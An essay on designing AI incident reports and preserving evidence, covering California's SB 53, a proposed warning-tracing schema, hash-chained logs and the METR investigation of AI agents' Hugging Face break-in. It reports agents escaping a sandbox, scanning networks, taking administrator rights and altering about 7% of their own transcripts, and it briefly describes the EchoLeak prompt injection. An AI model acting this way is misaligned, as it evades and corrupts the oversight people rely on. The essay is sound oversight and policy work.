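OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is an improvement because the law would no longer apply only after a death. But the definition closely fits the incident OpenAI had just had, and would leave out the theft of a model's weights and anything an agent does inside its developer's own network.

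The Institute for Law & AI proposes broader amendments. Developers would have to report certain observable events even if no harm followed, including any case where a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own. They would also have to report near misses and anything else they thought important to public safety. The state could compel records and testimony, and developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

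The next table is a rough estimate of how the two proposals would treat events already described.

| Event | SB 53 today | OpenAI's request | Broader amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team sees agents on the internet, late May | Probably not | Unclear, since no outside victim was known | Yes |
| Alert about scanning in OpenAI's network, June 27 | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Medicare portal breach | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
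| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account | No | No | Only if OpenAI thought it important to public safety |

The first two rows matter most for preventing harm. If the sighting around May 26 had counted as a discovery by OpenAI, the broader rule would have required a report by about June 10, a month before the break-in. Someone at OpenAI would then have had to write down what the agents were doing, which might have helped more than anything the state did with the report. The rule would have failed if the company had argued that a few researchers reading transcripts were not "the developer". California would need to define whose knowledge counts as the developer's, which neither proposal appears to do.

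A company that must report the incidents it discovers has a reason not to look for them. The Institute for Law & AI would therefore also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

The broader rule could generate too many reports. According to OpenAI, models routinely get around restrictions, so a literal duty to report every circumvention could overwhelm a small state office. In its draft guidance, the Commission similarly defends limiting reports to serious incidents because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action. With too many reports, California agency staff could develop alert fatigue, and a real warning might go unread there rather than at an AI company.

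*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. It proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and tests them on ten cases. One criterion is to judge incidents with the same root cause together, as EU rules already require banks to do with related computer failures. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour at the peak. Each image might rate as moderately harmful, but the combined harm was severe. Grouping would also help with warnings, because a company could file one report about agents escaping a sandbox and update it, instead of filing 700.

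Their results also show a weakness in this kind of test. The criteria discarded one of the ten cases, OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. The first criterion is whether AI helped cause the harm, and Gomez and colleagues treated ChatGPT only as a place where someone might have detected the danger. That is defensible if the aim is to decide which cases need several governments to cooperate, but a reporting law modeled on these criteria would exclude many cases in which a company held a warning and did nothing with it. Gomez and colleagues also considered including the delay before detection, but dropped it because they saw it as a feature of the monitoring rather than the incident. For an investigator tracing a warning, that delay would be among the most important details to record.

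The researchers acknowledge that their test was small and depended on their own judgement. They observe, more convincingly, that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early and have the least reason to report it. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reports.

In the American Enterprise Institute's report, John Bailey favours moving more slowly, starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing a detailed list of forbidden agent behaviours into law, since next year's agents will do things that aren't on it. The argument is weaker when applied to a question about earlier warnings, because answering it would not require a company to build or test anything differently, and the question would still make sense if the technology changed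 completely.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislating further. It accepts that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it treats how to sort incoming reports as one of the state's most important early choices. If the law is meant to gather evidence, four short items are a poor way to do it. A hundred such reports would show how often things went wrong, but not whether companies mostly needed better detectors or managers who took warnings seriously.

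California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new AI safety plans in September, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). On November 18 his administration published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, independent testing, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These are proposals, and a federal law could overtake them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would displace incident reporting under the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill's ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down its own transparency rules.

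Some improvements may not need a new law. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, which seems to set a minimum. The office could probably add optional boxes now for the date of discovery and for earlier warnings, although it might need legislation to make developers fill them in. New York's office has rule-making powers, and nobody has used its form yet.

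## A record that shows what happened to each warning

Adding a box for earlier warnings to California's or New York's form would help, but a company could fill in a single box without explaining how each warning was handled. At the pharmacy chain, the painkiller alert passed through a monitoring program to a reviewer and never reached the head of safety. The chain could truthfully write "one earlier alert, closed" without saying who closed it, why, or who was never told about it.

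A better design has three layers. The incident report links to a record for each earlier warning, and each warning record links to a separate entry for every person, team or program that handled it. Published proposals include some of these parts, but none of those described below has this structure.

### What published proposals already contain

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists 30 fields for a standard AI incident database. Four hold confidential details from the person submitting the report. Agarwal and Nene compared the other 26 with two public collections and found six that neither collection had, including the software version and the cause of the incident. Eight of the fields are for different kinds of harm. The only date is the date of the incident, and no field covers an earlier warning,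 who received it or what they decided.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) audits existing AI reporting forms by the kinds of information they request. Two of its categories come closer to showing what happened to a warning. "Discovery method" is how someone found the problem, such as testing or monitoring, and "reporting links" point to places where someone has already submitted or documented it. A link to an old complaint would prove that the complaint existed, but not that anyone read it.

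Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles for AI incident reports:

- *Iterative*: reporters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the body that receives the first one gives it a number that links the rest.
- *Pragmatic*: the first report covers only what a reporter can reasonably know by then. Detailed technical and causal analysis can follow.
- *Epistemically transparent*: reporters specify whether each answer is known, estimated or unknown.
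- *Unambiguous*: questions suggest what to look for. A form should list possible causes, such as data or governance failures, instead of just asking for the "likely causality".
- *Analysable*: software can read the reports, so researchers can add their own categories and compare cases.

All five principles apply to warnings as well as incidents. For example, people may answer no to "Were there earlier warnings?" because they think only of formal alerts. A less ambiguous form would list monitoring alerts, test results, support tickets, customer complaints, and staff emails and chats, with a separate answer for each.

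Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the designers of a reporting system must settle what information a report contains, which events count, who reports them and when, who receives the information, and what penalties and protections apply. The schema below covers only the first of these.

### The proposed fields

| Part | Field | What goes in it | Origin |
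|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Number and stage | Initial, follow-up or final, with a shared number | Sidhu and colleagues |
| Incident report | Earlier warnings | Links to the warning records, or "none found" and where staff searched | New |
| Warning record | Source | Who or what raised the warning, and how they found the problem | Adapted from *FLARE-AI* |
| Warning record | Original content | The exact words or alert text, and when it was written | Adapted from drug-safety reports |
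| Warning record | Decision-makers | Every role that could have stopped or changed the activity, or escalated the warning | New |
| Warning record | Related warnings | Links to other warnings, with who made each link and when | New |
| Warning record | Similar warnings closed | How many warnings of this kind staff or software closed in the previous 90 days | New |
| Entry | Handler | The role, and whether a person, a team or software filled it | New |
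| Entry | Authority | Whether the handler could stop, change or escalate | New |
| Entry | Content received | The words that reached this handler, and who sent them | New |
| Entry | Time sent | When the message left the sender | Hospital alert logs |
| Entry | Time opened | When the handler opened it, or "never" | Hospital alert logs |
| Entry | Assessment | What the handler thought could go wrong, and how likely it was | New |
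| Entry | Decision | Stop, change, escalate, carry on or wait | Adapted from European drug-signal records |
| Entry | Reason | The threshold applied, and why the evidence met it or fell short | Adapted from European drug-signal records |
| Entry | Dissent | Who disagreed, and why | New |
| Entry | Action taken | What the handler did, whom they told and in what words | New |
| Entry | If nobody replies | Who gets the warning next and when, or what stops automatically | Hospital escalation rules |

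The three-layer structure and the fields marked "new" are an original synthesis, as is the classification procedure that follows. Nobody has tested them together.

Every answer also needs one of four marks: known, estimated, unknown or withheld. The first three come from Sidhu and colleagues. "Withheld" is an addition for cases where the company has the answer but will not give it. The company should also give its reasons for withholding an answer. A regulator can then challenge the refusal, which is hard to do when an answer is left blank.

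The marks are most useful when the answer is "none". If a company leaves "dissent" blank, a reader might assume that everyone agreed. "None (known)" means someone asked the people involved, while "unknown" means nobody could find out. For the same reason, a company that found no earlier warnings should list the places it searched, because finding none in the monitoring tool's alerts is much weaker evidence if nobody checked the staff chat.

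The list of decision-makers is needed because a record of who handled a warning will leave out anyone who never received it. The head of safety, for example, would have no entry for the painkiller alert. Unless the list includes her role, nobody will ask why the alert did not reach her.

The count of similar warnings provides the denominator for a base rate. Gailmard and colleagues point out that incident reports cannot show how large a risk is without base rates, such as how widely people use a model. A base rate also helps in judging a dismissal, as it does when a doctor overrides a warning.

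Each warning should keep the same number when it moves from an alert to a ticket to an email. Without that number, an investigator may have to guess whether "the scanning thing" in a chat message refers to Tuesday's alert or Thursday's. Cybersecurity already uses unique identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities, as Turri (2026) notes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

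### Turning the entries into a label

An investigator goes through five questions for each warning and each decision-maker, counting only what happened before the harm:

1. Had any person read the warning? If not, it was *unseen*.
2. Had it reached this decision-maker in words that still conveyed the danger? If not, it was *not passed up*.
3. Is there a decision by this decision-maker on record? If not, it was *unanswered*.
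4. Did they decide to stop or change the activity, or to escalate the warning? If not, it was *dismissed*.
5. If they did, they *accepted* it. Was the response late, incomplete or badly carried out?

If the investigator cannot answer a question, the label is "cannot tell", followed by the name of the missing field. But for question 3, an investigator who has searched the company's files and found no decision can answer no, even though someone may have made a decision aloud and not recorded it. An outsider who has only the company's published account should call any label provisional.

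A warning counts as having reached someone once it is delivered to them. If the reviewer had emailed the painkiller alert to the head of safety and she had not opened the email, the warning would count as unanswered at her level, and the entry "time opened: never" would show why.

A decision to wait also leaves a warning unanswered. Suppose a manager writes "look again on Friday, when we have the test results" and somebody gets hurt on Wednesday. The manager has not rejected the warning, and others can judge from the recorded reason whether waiting was sensible. The French regulator's handling of Mediator also counts as a decision to wait.

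### Coding the June 27 alert

OpenAI describes the alert of June 27, 2026 in three sentences of its technical report. Coding the alert from those sentences leaves much of its entry blank, even though OpenAI is a fairly open company.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes a way to code AI incidents for insurers, with one column for the evidence available from public sources and another for the evidence a claim would need. The table borrows this format for the on-call staff's entry.

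| Field | Public answer | Mark | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | On-call response staff; no names or numbers | Known | The on-call rota, for the names |
| Authority | Not given | Unknown | The response plan in force in June |
| Content received | A monitoring tool's alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many computers for a way in | Estimated | The text of the alert |
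| Time sent | June 27, no hour | Estimated | The monitoring tool's log |
| Time opened | Not given | Unknown | The pager or ticket log |
| Assessment | Apparently not serious enough to stop the run | Estimated | The severity rating and investigation notes |
| Decision | Advised that the run did not need to stop | Known | |
| Reason | Not given | Unknown | The ticket, or interviews |
| Dissent | Not given | Unknown | Chat messages, or interviews |
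| Action taken | The run apparently continued; nobody has said who received the advice | Estimated | The ticket's history and the run's logs |
| If nobody replies | Apparently nothing; an automatic stop was still in development in August | Estimated | The response plan in force in June |

Only two of the 11 answers are known. OpenAI could probably find out within an hour when someone opened the alert and whether the on-call staff could stop the run themselves. The reason and any dissent may not be written down anywhere.

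In this table, "unknown" means only that OpenAI has not published the answer. If OpenAI filled in the form itself, it would have to choose between "unknown" and "withheld". Entering "unknown" as the reason would mean that the company had looked and could not explain why its staff let the run continue.

The public account also omits how many similar warnings were closed, which could change how we judge the decision. If the on-call staff had closed 200 port-sweep alerts from hacking tests that month, this advice was routine, and the fault may lie with whoever let the alerts become routine. If this was the only such alert, the staff had less excuse for treating it lightly.

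The procedure gives a provisional "dismissed" for the on-call staff, on the assumption that they could at least have escalated the alert. It stops at question 2 for whoever received their advice, because no recipient is named. The incident leaders' label is "not passed up" if the ticket stayed with the on-call staff, but "unanswered" if the ticket mentioned the message board and went into a queue that one of the leaders was supposed to read.

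### Weak warnings that matter only together

Some dangers become visible only when someone combines several minor signs. Suppose one test run in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and a certain odd behaviour is three times as common in those runs as in healthy ones. A reviewer who sees it once should raise the estimated chance of trouble from 0.1% to 0.3%, which hardly justifies stopping anything. Five different signs of the same strength multiply the odds by 3 five times, from 1:999 to 243:999, which is a chance of about 20%.

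If five reviewers each saw one sign, each could reasonably have closed their alert, but anyone who had seen all five signs should have stopped the run. The calculation assumes the signs are independent. If one faulty sensor produced all five, the chance is still about 0.3%.

An investigator should label the five alerts separately and ask whether anyone had combined them before the harm. If someone had, the combination was also a warning and needs its own record. One example is the consultants' comparison of deaths with the staff rota at the Countess of Chester Hospital.

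If nobody had combined the signs, no combined warning existed, so "unseen" would be the wrong label. After a disaster, an investigator may connect five closed alerts that nobody had connected at the time, so the "related warnings" field includes the date of each link. The failure in such a case is that no person or program was responsible for checking alerts across teams, or that the one responsible lacked access to some of them.

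According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), other fields already have tested mechanisms for aggregation and for triggers that work before harm occurs. A company could start with a crude rule, such as having a senior reviewer examine any system with three closed warnings from different sources within a month. Requiring different sources would stop one noisy detector from triggering the rule every day. The rule would still produce false alarms and miss signs spread over a longer period or across systems that nobody had thought to connect.

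### Alerts that software closes

Companies increasingly use AI to triage alerts, and the AI may close an alert that no person has read. The procedure classes that warning as unseen, not dismissed, even if the company says its system "reviewed and closed" it, because a decision-maker must be a person or a body of people.

Someone decided that software could close alerts of this kind, and an investigator needs a record of that decision too. The software's entry should include its version, the score it gave the alert, the threshold in force and the name of whoever approved the threshold. That person is responsible for the rule but did not dismiss this particular alert, because they never considered it.

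A language model that closes an alert can also write a plausible explanation for doing so. The explanation belongs in the record as the software's output, but an investigator should not treat it like a reviewer's reason, because it may have little to do with why the model closed the alert.

Sidhu and colleagues would prohibit software from suppressing high-severity alerts or new types of anomaly. For a danger nobody has seen before, the second ban matters more, since a filter may give the danger a low severity score because it resembles nothing in the filter's training data. That unfamiliarity also makes the ban hard to apply, because the software first has to recognise that an alert is new.

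Companies should also have people read a random sample of the closed alerts. Suppose software closes 100,000 alerts a month, and experts read 500 and find two that a person should have seen. That is 0.4%, which suggests about 400 wrongly closed alerts a month. With only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400. Even so, the company would know that it had a problem, and an investigator could check whether managers had received the figure.

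### A general concern raised months earlier

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face break-in were worried about monitoring during tests in general. Nobody has suggested that they predicted an attack on a particular company. If such general concerns never count as warnings, incident reports won't show when a company ignored its most far-sighted employees, but counting all of them would add years of complaints to every report.

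A workable test is whether the concern identified the activity or the safeguard that later failed, and whether a decision-maker could have acted on it at the time. The emails seem to pass because they were about monitoring, while the older complaints about spies fail.

The record should state that the concern was general, because rejecting a general concern is a different judgement from rejecting an alert about a run in progress. Executives who decide not to expand monitoring weigh its cost against many possible problems, most of which will never happen.

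By the time someone investigates an old concern, the executive who promised a fix may have left, and a reorganisation may have split the team that was working on it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend documenting changes to oversight structures when they happen. This would let an investigator find out who held the relevant role at a given time and whether anyone took over the unfinished work.

### A warning that changes on its way up

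Suppose the pharmacy chain's monitoring program had logged "Chatbot recommended 8 g of paracetamol a day; the maximum is 4 g". The reviewer passes this to her manager as "dosage error, caught by the customer". The manager then writes "three minor accuracy issues, all resolved" in the weekly summary for the head of safety. Each version is a defensible summary of the previous one, but the head of safety can't tell from what she receives that her chatbot could poison someone.

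Storing the words each handler received and passed on shows where the danger was left out, in this case in the manager's summary. The answer to question 2 is no for the head of safety, so her level is labelled "not passed up".

This part of the procedure requires judgement, and senior people could abuse it by claiming that a message was too vague to alarm them. A fair test is whether a competent person in that role, reading only the message, would have known what could go wrong or known to ask. "Three minor accuracy issues" fails this test, but "three dosage errors" passes because anyone responsible for a pharmacy's safety should want to know how large the errors were.

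AI-written summaries make this problem more common. A head of safety may read a one-line digest of 40 alerts without reading the alerts themselves, and the same test determines whether any of those warnings reached her.

### The burden on reporters

An incident with five earlier warnings, each with four handlers, would need 20 entries of 11 fields each, or 220 answers. No company could answer them all well in the 72 hours New York will allow.

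People should not need to type most of those answers. Alert and messaging software can fill in the handler, the words received, the times and what happens if nobody replies, and a list of roles can supply each handler's authority. People would have to write the assessment, decision, reason, dissent and action. If half the handlers were software, people would have 10 entries to complete, with about 50 answers in total. Staff who had recorded their reasons at the time could copy them, while a company that had recorded nothing would have to interview its staff. Most of the work therefore falls on companies with poor records, which gives them some incentive to keep better ones.

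Day to day, staff would fill in all five human fields only for escalated or disputed warnings. After an incident, the company would complete the entries for every warning linked to the incident.

Gailmard and colleagues, who looked at 21 studies of American reporting systems, recommend that mandatory reporting at first cover only narrowly defined, severe events, with voluntary reports for the rest. They warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with low-quality reports. This is a reason to limit how many reports are required, but each report can still be longer. A regulator that receives 20 reports a year can read the history of the warnings behind each one, which would be impossible with 20,000.

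However, a narrow rule will exclude most near misses, the cases where a record of ignored warnings could still prevent harm. Voluntary reports might cover some of these. Small organisations also need lighter requirements. Gailmard and colleagues suggest matching obligations to a reporter's size, technical skill and access to the model's output, so the pharmacy chain might supply its alert history and leave the technical questions to the company that made the model.

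### A short report first

A company should file the incident report in two stages. The first version, due within days, would identify the system, the harm so far, whether the danger is continuing, and when the company became aware of it. It would also include one question about warnings, to be answered "found", "searched and found none" or "not yet searched". The full warning records would follow within a fixed period, such as 60 days.

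A company that must explain everything in the first week, before it has found all the earlier warnings, will either guess or write as little as possible. People also tend to defend their first account even after better evidence appears. Staff who are still trying to stop the harm have more urgent work than finding out who read an earlier warning.

Delay also does harm, because memories change and managers have time to agree on a version of events. So the first report should also name the people and systems that handled each warning found so far, though nobody should have to justify anything yet. An investigator can then interview those people before the company finishes its own account.

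Some companies will file the short initial report and never send the final one. With the shared number that Sidhu and colleagues propose, the regulator can easily list every initial report that has no final report after 60 days. "Not yet searched" should also expire then, and a company that still has not looked for earlier warnings should have to explain why.

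## Whether the evidence survives and can be trusted

Explaining why a warning failed requires records of what the AI system did and when, and records of what staff learned about it and how they responded. For the Hugging Face break-in, the agents' transcripts are system records, and the on-call staff's ticket for the June 27 alert is a staff record.

An investigation needs records of both what the AI agents did and what people said about it. Even a perfect transcript of an attack doesn't show whether anyone read it, and an email complaining that the agents are behaving oddly is hard to judge without the transcript it refers to.

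### What the AI system did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the records needed to explain why an agent caused harm. The cause may be how developers built the system, the circumstances of the task (for example, a web page with malicious instructions), or an error the agent made as it worked, such as overlooking an important input. Different records help test each explanation.

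| Records | What they include | A question they can answer about the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside material the model received, its written reasoning, its answers and actions, with times and identifiers | Did the medicines database return the wrong dose, or did the model misread the right one? |
| System details | The exact version, its settings, its documentation and a log of changes | Did somebody update the safety filter the night before? |
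| Tool information | Each tool and its version, what the agent tried to do with it, what came back, and any errors | Did the database time out, leaving the model to guess? |

Even complete logs need careful reading. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning, though often the best clue to what went wrong, does not always match the process that produced the answer. Some faults show up only when an investigator reruns the same version of the model under the same conditions, so a company has to keep the old version as well as its logs.

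Public databases hold almost none of this evidence, because companies rarely volunteer logs that contain their trade secrets and customers' private messages. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public notices describe the attack but don't show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's request or recognized that they came from someone else and followed them anyway, and these two faults might need different repairs.

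They propose putting a redacted log in the incident report and having the company keep the full one for investigators. This is sensible, but their list covers only the agent and its tools, not what the company's staff had heard before the incident.

The evidence is usually spread across several ticketing, email and chat programs, each with its own clock and its own rules for deleting old material.

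### Logs that reveal tampering

People who fear blame have a reason to change a record after an incident. An append-only log makes this harder by letting people and programs add entries but not edit or delete them. But an administrator can often switch that restriction off, so a careful company also makes changes detectable, usually with hash chaining.

A hash function turns any text into a short code called a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from both the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. The table shows how this would work for the painkiller alert, using invented, shortened fingerprints. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character codes.

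| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, monitor flags a double dose | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:05, reviewer opens the alert | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 09:07, reviewer closes it as "isolated error" | b94a | 2f60 |

Suppose that after the second customer falls ill, somebody changes entry 2 to say that the reviewer never opened the alert. Anyone who recalculates the entry's fingerprint gets e083 instead of b94a. The forger can replace b94a with e083, but then entry 3's fingerprint, 2f60, no longer matches, because the software calculated it using b94a. The forger therefore has to recalculate the fingerprints of entry 3 and every later entry.

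Someone with the right access can use a computer to rewrite the log's chain of fingerprints in seconds, so an outsider needs to keep a record of it. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to a regulator or an auditor every evening, a rewritten chain will end in a different fingerprint from the one the outsider holds. The outsider learns nothing about the alert itself, so the company gives up very little confidentiality. The company can also log a fingerprint of each customer's conversation instead of the conversation itself, and later delete the conversation for privacy reasons without breaking the chain.

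The chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If a colleague was using the reviewer's account at 09:05, entry 2 was wrong from the start, and the chain will preserve the mistake. It also can't reveal that an entry was never written, or that someone changed the log before the evening's fingerprint went out. If the company destroys the whole log, the outsider can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

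A newer difficulty is that AI agents under investigation may be able to write to the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research evaluated. A hash chain would not expose false material that was added before the record was hashed. A company also needs a second record, made by a separate machine that the agents cannot reach, and someone to compare the two.

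The investigators did a version of this to check how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the period. OpenAI copied the board itself on July 20, and by July 19 agents had administrator rights over the systems that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

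### How long the records last

Routine deletion probably destroys more evidence than forgery does. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems and organisations that use them must keep any automatically generated system logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years. The EU has postponed all of these duties, and none of them covers messages between staff.

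The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the shooting, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the messages before anyone knew they mattered. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to keep what they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, but the earliest warnings may already be gone by the time a company starts gathering.

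Some AI companies keep conversations longer if they look dangerous. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. This protects customers' privacy and preserves the cases a reviewer is most likely to ask about. But the conversations the detector missed are deleted first, and an investigator needs those to find out how good the detector was. Some business customers have agreements that the company will store nothing.

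Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer where agents handle money or do other risky tasks. A company could also keep a small random sample of unflagged conversations for longer, with names removed.

In the United States, a company has to stop deleting relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect to be sued. Courts can also order a company to keep specific data. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted themselves, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in their copyright cases. OpenAI objected that this invaded the privacy of people uninvolved in the cases. Its duty to keep new data under the order ended that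 September.

Workplace messages are often easier to lose than a chatbot's logs. At Google, one-to-one chats with history turned off disappeared after 24 hours. After Epic Games sued Google over its app store in August 2020, Google let individual employees decide which chats were relevant and whether to turn history on. In March 2023, Judge James Donato ruled that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had meant to keep them out of the case. He later told the jury that it could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google's case.

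That remedy works only if somebody expects a lawsuit when the messages vanish. If OpenAI's on-call staff had discussed the June 27 alert in a chat with a 24-hour limit, the discussion would have disappeared two weeks before the break-in, when nobody had reason to expect one. No judge would call that misconduct, but the record of why staff let the run continue would still be gone. Companies should therefore start preserving messages about a serious warning when the warning arrives. Ticketing software could do this by copying the linked chat into the ticket whenever someone escalates or closes the ticket.

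### How investigators established what Cruise's staff knew

Well-kept workplace messages can settle many questions, as an investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise showed. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The regulators needed to know about the dragging because it meant the car had made a second, separate mistake. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding this information. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. Although this dispute was about what people knew and communicated after a harm, the method of settling it is the same as for a dispute about a warning before one.

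Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to explain what the car had done. Exponent used the car's data to establish that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which led the car to pull over. Quinn Emanuel examined the human records, reviewing more than 200,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

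The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators on October 3. They included senior leaders and members of the legal and government affairs teams. Because the information reached the top of the company within a day, nobody there could plausibly blame a failure to pass it on.

It was harder to establish what the regulators had learned. Cruise's leaders had decided to play the video without explaining it. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing it clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Both sides' accounts could therefore be partly true. A calendar entry and a copy of the video would have suggested that Cruise had told the regulators everything, and it took interviews to show that officials may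 have missed the dragging. It is similarly unclear what executives have learned when a manager shows them an alarming chart for ten seconds in a video call.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to deceive regulators.

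Cruise had also filed written reports on the crash with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and these left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions.

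The law firm's findings on who knew what, and when, held up well because they rested on time-stamped messages that others could check. Its conclusion about intent looks weaker given Cruise's later admission. The two don't flatly contradict each other, since a company can admit an offence without anyone proving what a particular executive intended. But a firm working for the company has the most room to be generous when it judges intent.

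### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose outside researchers instead of a law firm for its first independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought such an investigator should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggested that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts quickly, since a full one might take months.

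It got something much closer to the narrow kind. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises between July 29 and August 16. They worked on seven questions agreed with OpenAI, all about the models and the test. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope. The questions therefore didn't cover the alerts of June 27 and July 5, although both fell within the agreed period.

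METR's investigators could not run the internal model mainly responsible for the intrusion, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had no direct access to the company's systems, though they could ask for more data and often got it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

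OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could state whether the redactions mattered, and it says nothing important is missing except where noted. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

METR acknowledges that it wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. It still stands by its conclusions. Few investigators admit this kind of influence, and the admission makes the report more credible. It also shows that a company can influence what an investigator writes without threatening anyone, because the company decides whether to invite investigators again.

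### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer arrangements. Anthropic gives METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR's remit includes incidents, so in principle it could ask who knew about one beforehand.

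Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories that it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. One category is material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. This could matter a great deal for missed warnings, because a company's lawyers often lead the internal inquiry after a serious incident, and their interview notes may be the best record of who knew what.

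OpenAI's scheme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

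Two of the conditions would seriously hinder tracing a warning. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told an assessor, "I told my manager about the message board in May", and there was no email, the assessor could publish this only with OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but readers still wouldn't know what it was. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be wrong and gossip can damage people, but it especially limits what Apollo can publish about spoken warnings.

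The second obstacle is that Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The main attacker at Hugging Face was such a model. METR and Redwood were able to write about it in August, so Transluce's terms are stricter on this point. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above OpenAI's managers will see them.

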